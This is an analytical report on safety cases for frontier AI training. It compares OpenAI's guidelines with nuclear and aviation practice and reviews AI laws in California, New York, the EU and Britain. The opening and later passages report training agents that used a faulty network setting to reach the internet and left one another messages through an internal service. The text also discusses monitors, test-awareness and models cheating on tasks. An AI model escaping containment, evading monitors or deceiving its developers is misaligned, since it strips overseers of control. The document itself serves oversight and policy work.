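By then the new research controls had also failed. On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI started its largest run, an agent in training used a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. In August OpenAI had described controls designed so that one compromised component would not be enough to reach the internet, but a single faulty setting apparently was enough.

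This time the monitors were running and flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began to check it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. Under its August rules, staff should pause an activity within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert unless they can establish it is a false alarm. Either this alert did not get top priority, staff misjudged it, or they did not follow the rule.

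### What a safety case for training must argue

OpenAI published its guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, during the September pause. They propose requiring structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This partly addresses the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI researchers begin the safety argument at deployment. British nuclear operators must begin theirs at the design stage.

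The argument has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary for a Chinese financial news site.

The developer has to show how alignment training reduces the chance that a model learns to misbehave. People and automated tools review the training data, and AI agents look for badly designed tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The developer also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. This requirement resembles the "production excellence" that ONR expects of reactor software. Production excellence is harder to argue for an AI model, because a programmer can compare code with a specification, but nobody can yet determine a model's aims from its training data.

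For containment, the developer must put several layers of security around both the model and the computers it runs on, and keep attacking those layers to find weaknesses. It must also keep tamper-proof records of what its agents did, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

The developer needs a monitoring system that catches a high proportion of the known kinds of misbehaviour. Like EDF's crack forecasts at Hunterston, it could miss a kind that nobody expected. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work, which gives any developer in a hurry a reason to monitor less.

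### Dissent reports, vetoes and automatic pauses

OpenAI also proposed checks on the people who write and approve the case:

| Proposed check | Established counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the training team writes a "dissent report", and the team must respond | EDF's internal independent assessment | The dissenter has to look for holes in the argument |
| Each senior reviewer can veto the run | ONR's power to withhold permission | The reviewers work for OpenAI |
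| The leaders of a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews | The British military's duty holder | A duty holder signs a yearly statement that the risk is tolerable |
| Auditors and the board's oversight committee can see the case | ONR's inspectors | Access does not include the power to refuse |
| A run pauses if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time | A reactor's protection system | The reactor system responds to the danger itself |
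| A new problem that could invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause all affected runs | Grounding an aircraft type | OpenAI decides whether the case still holds |
| The developer can trace every use of a misaligned model's output | A medical-device recall | The output may already have shaped other models |

The automatic pause would not have helped on 20 September, because a person began checking the alert after three minutes. The alert would have counted as acknowledged, and the work would have continued. A pause triggered by the internet connection itself would have been much closer to what a reactor's protection system does.

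The strictest item on the list is the plan to pause training runs when the safety case no longer holds. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying even though it knew that a central assumption about the aircraft was in doubt. Under OpenAI's rule, a newly discovered security flaw should stop the affected training until the company has dealt with it. But stopping a large run is expensive, so the rule depends on the company's willingness to admit that a flaw matters.

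The individual vetoes are a change from the Preparedness Framework, which let leaders overrule their advisers. The reviewers include the head of safety, the chief scientist, and a head or vice president of research. Any one of them can stop a run without persuading the others, which the Boeing engineers who questioned MCAS could not do. However, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) also lists research heads and vice presidents among the managers accountable for the run. One of the vetoes could therefore belong to someone reviewing their own project, which does no harm as long as the other reviewers are willing to use theirs.

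Like a counter-case, the dissent report is a remedy for confirmation bias. It depends on employees who feel free to criticise a project that their managers want to finish. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. The three wrote to the company's oversight bodies that former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Their letter gives only their side of a dispute that mainly concerned contacts with outsiders, and it does not mention dissent reports. But employees asked to write a dissent report that autumn would have had reason to wonder how much they could safely criticise.

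The letter also urged OpenAI to keep a promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Auditors would need similar access to verify a safety case rather than just read it.

### No standard, no outside refusal, no publication

OpenAI did not specify how safe a training run has to be. Its reviewers can veto a run, but they have no agreed basis for doing so, so two of them could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. ONR's inspectors have numerical risk levels and the ALARP test, and aircraft engineers have a probability limit for each class of failure. OpenAI has already defined severe harm, so it could at least state the highest acceptable chance of causing it. Reviewers could then also calculate how the risk adds up over many runs. If each run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing severe harm,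 200 independent runs would have about a 2% chance of causing it at least once.

The guidelines also give nobody outside the company the power to refuse. The closest thing to an outside body is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says these safety decisions are the one area where the nonprofit kept total control. The committee may therefore have other ways to stop a run, but the guidelines give it only access to the safety case.

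OpenAI promised to publish its findings after serious misalignment incidents and to notify affected third parties as soon as possible, but it did not promise to publish its safety cases. Established industries often keep theirs confidential too, but an official with the power to withhold approval has read them. Without such an official, publication is the main way for outsiders to find mistakes. DeepMind and Anthropic have both published at least part of their safety arguments.

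OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It thinks they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". New abilities and behaviours can appear as models improve, so evidence about one model may not apply to the next. Aircraft engineers do not have this problem to the same degree, since a larger engine does not gain new kinds of abilities.

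This is a good reason to expect weaker evidence, but it does not explain the lack of an acceptance standard or an outside veto. ONR faced a similar problem with the cracking at Hunterston and gave permission for a few months at a time. An AI developer could approve a fixed amount of training, examine the model, and write a new justification before continuing.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in early October and argued that AI companies should learn from nuclear plants' layers of backup and slow planning. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as Constantin reported. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, improving its monitoring and working more with outside testers.

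### What had changed by December

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes the safeguards at three stages: research, use by staff and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment training to prevent harm by itself. Once staff use a model, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so safety depends much more on the model's own behaviour. OpenAI therefore first tests the model's alignment and how easy the model is to monitor.

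By then the company had fixed the weakness in the automatic pause. 日本時事新聞 reported that if the company's monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet, they stop the work and alert the security team. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. If the central control system fails, frontier models in research stop producing output, much as a reactor's control rods drop when they lose power. The automatic stop probably matters more than the 35-second manual stop. In September a person was looking at the alert within minutes, so most of the delay probably came from deciding what to do.

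On 29 November OpenAI proposed that all frontier developers adopt shared thresholds, and that each show it has adequate safeguards before taking a model past the next threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, the company argued that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. Shared rules would reduce that pressure, which dissent reports and internal vetoes cannot remove.

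OpenAI suggested judging when a model has reached a threshold by using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is easy to compare over time, but it measures general progress rather than danger. In July OpenAI misjudged a model similar in size to one it already knew, and a general measure like perplexity might have encouraged the same mistake.

OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model. That is a sensible start, because OpenAI's safeguards depend heavily on reading models' written reasoning. The check could also be hard to pass. Korbak and colleagues warned in October that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, and quoted Pachocki's view that the ability to monitor them was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold would be or what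 a developer would have to show to pass it.

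## Which parts of a safety case the law now demands of AI companies

OpenAI's guidelines are not binding, but legislators have begun to require parts of a safety case from the largest AI companies. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with it.

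Such laws can impose three distinct duties. The first is to publish a policy that explains how the company will judge its models in general. The second is to argue that the risks of a particular model are acceptable, which is the core of a safety case. The third is to wait for an official to accept that argument before going ahead, as EDF had to at Hunterston B.

| Jurisdiction | Publish a policy | Justify a particular model | Obtain permission before release |
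|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Only a public summary of risk assessments and results | No |
| New York, from 2027 | Yes | Only a transparency report | No |
| European Union, under the Code | Policy goes to the regulator, with a public summary if necessary | Yes, to the regulator | No |
| United Kingdom | No | No | No |

### What California can and cannot demand

California's SB 53 applies in full to a developer with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The company must publish a "frontier AI framework", follow it and review it every year. The framework describes the company's approach to ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its own internal use of its models. If the company makes a material change, it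 must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's agreement.

When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't have to hire any evaluators, so a company that used none can comply by saying so. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

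Under SB 53, the state's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. A weak argument is not in itself a violation. A statement made in good faith is lawful if it was reasonable, so a court might penalise a misleading argument that no reasonable company would have made. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that could face it. The law gives no official the power to send an assessment back for more work or to keep a model off the market.

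The duty to follow the framework also depends on what the company wrote in it. A promise of "appropriate" testing is very hard to break compared with a promise of four weeks of testing, so the law gives companies a reason to be vague. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement the law, lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California faces.

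### Incidents that California would not hear about

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. For this law, a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
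- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Most of the break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 probably fall outside this list. Neither company reported injuries or damage on that scale, so only the last item could apply. Anthropic found that its models had not tried to conceal anything in its four incidents. OpenAI's case is less clear, because its models used an internal software service to reach the internet and leave one another messages. It would qualify only if someone showed that this was deception and that it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

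American medical-device makers must report dangerous malfunctions even if nobody was hurt. SB 53 has no general requirement to report near misses, although these are often the earliest sign that a safety argument is wrong.

### How New York differs

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. According to Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it largely follows California's law but requires developers to disclose incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. That power may matter more than the shorter deadline, since the office could close some loopholes without waiting for the legislature. The law firm Davis Polk says the office and the state's Attorney General will share enforcement.

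New York's final RAISE Act dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California does protect whistleblowers, at least employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents.

### The European model report

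The AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

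Those duties do not explicitly include a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. That comes from the Code of Practice, in its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). A company that signs the Code sets criteria in advance for the risk it will accept, with a safety margin, and goes ahead with a model only if the model meets them. It then sends the Commission's AI Office a "model report", which includes:

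- a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
- the results of its risk assessments, with any available reports from independent evaluators

This is closer to a safety case than anything in the American state laws. The conditions in the second item serve partly the same purpose as operating limits at a nuclear plant. But the company chooses both those conditions and the criteria for acceptable risk, whereas ONR sets the risk levels for nuclear plants.

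The Code also requires evaluation by qualified independent outsiders, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need them if its model is at least about as safe as an earlier model that went through the full process and was safe enough. It is also excused if it looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, but could not appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

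The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. This could be a serious incident or a new way of using the model that makes it more capable. The company must also send an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, unless an exception applies, such as when the model has not changed. This gives the justification something like the expiry date that Buhl and colleagues wanted for AI safety cases.

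A developer can submit the report on the day the model goes on sale, and the AI Office need not approve it. The Code is also voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, and Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025. CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance in other ways. The written justification is therefore strongly encouraged, but a company could try to meet its legal duty without it.

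### The Commission's first inquiries

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike California, the Commission can order a model off the market, but the model stays on sale until the Commission acts.

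Its first test concerns the break-ins. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

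The Act may not cover these break-ins, because it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. OpenAI never planned to release the main model in its July break-in, so the exclusion seems to fit that incident well. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but neither company had meant its models to reach real targets. The Code, however, treats risk assessment as a task for the model's whole life, including its development. If the companies successfully argue that the exclusion applies, the only Western regulator with the power to withdraw a frontier model will have little say over the stage at which these break-ins happened.

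### Proposals in Britain

Britain has required nuclear safety cases since 1965 but has no statute on the safety of frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps. Three match what the established industries require: independent verification of safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and a power to restrict or halt deployment.

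The UK AI Security Institute relies on companies' cooperation to test their models. The committee points out that this does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action if the institute and the company disagree about the model's safety. It wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm, and it holds that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. The first gap it lists is that nobody has yet defined the acceptable risks. Until someone does, independent verifiers could check a company's test results but would have no agreed standard for judging whether they were good enough.

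On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles to MPs: human control, transparency, independent verification and "AI for good" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). None of them would require a company to obtain permission. Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, as METR's staff already do at Anthropic by agreement. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence.

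### Whether companies act on outside findings

Independent evaluation is useful only if someone responds to the results. Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of such responses in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under the companies' own policies, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

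They found no specific and proportionate response on the public record for 154 of those 179 (86%). A response counted only if the company documented a particular fix, such as a new safeguard, and attributed it to the finding.

Companies may have acted on some of that 86% of findings, either by fixing a flaw quietly or by fixing it before release without mentioning the evaluator. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company quietly fixed a flaw or left it in place.

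Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, with binding action in only one case. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up. A legislature could adopt much of this without requiring approval for new models. For instance, it could require companies to respond to every significant finding in writing by a deadline, and let the evaluator check the repair.

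### The case for and against prior approval

Prior approval requires the company to make a convincing argument before anyone is exposed to the model. Without it, officials have to discover a danger, establish that it is real and act while people are already using the product. The FAA was in that position after the first 737 MAX crash, and the aircraft kept flying until a second one crashed. A power to recall is also almost useless once a developer has published a model's weights. The case for prior approval is hardest to answer for such irreversible releases, and the Commons committee lists weak safeguards for them as a separate gap.

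Opponents doubt that officials could judge the models well enough. The FAA had to approve the 737 MAX, but it knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work. Singer and colleagues describe a wider dilemma in which governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence first.

Mistaken refusals would also have a cost. Suppose that 2 models in every 100 are too dangerous to release, and that reviewers correctly stop 80% of those but also hold up 10% of the safe ones. They would stop

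2 × 0.8 = 1.6 dangerous models and delay 98 × 0.1 = 9.8 safe ones,

or about six safe models for each dangerous one. That is a good bargain if the dangerous models could kill thousands of people and the delays last a few weeks. It is a poor one if the harm is modest and hospitals or security teams wait a year for a better model. Approval in one country would also do little about open-weight models from developers elsewhere, and the committee notes that Chinese companies are releasing more of these.

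The lack of an agreed limit on risk is not a strong reason to prefer recalls to prior approval, because the Commission will also need some idea of what is unacceptable before it can withdraw a model. Under a recall system, though, the public goes on using the model while officials decide, whereas prior approval delays its release until they have decided.

A more practical objection is that release may be the wrong time for the check. The break-ins took place during testing, so a law that required approval only before release would have prevented none of them. ONR's licence conditions cover a plant from design to decommissioning, and a similar AI law would have to cover training and internal use. Regulators would then supervise research from week to week, which is far more intrusive than inspecting a finished product and would require many more people who understand the work.
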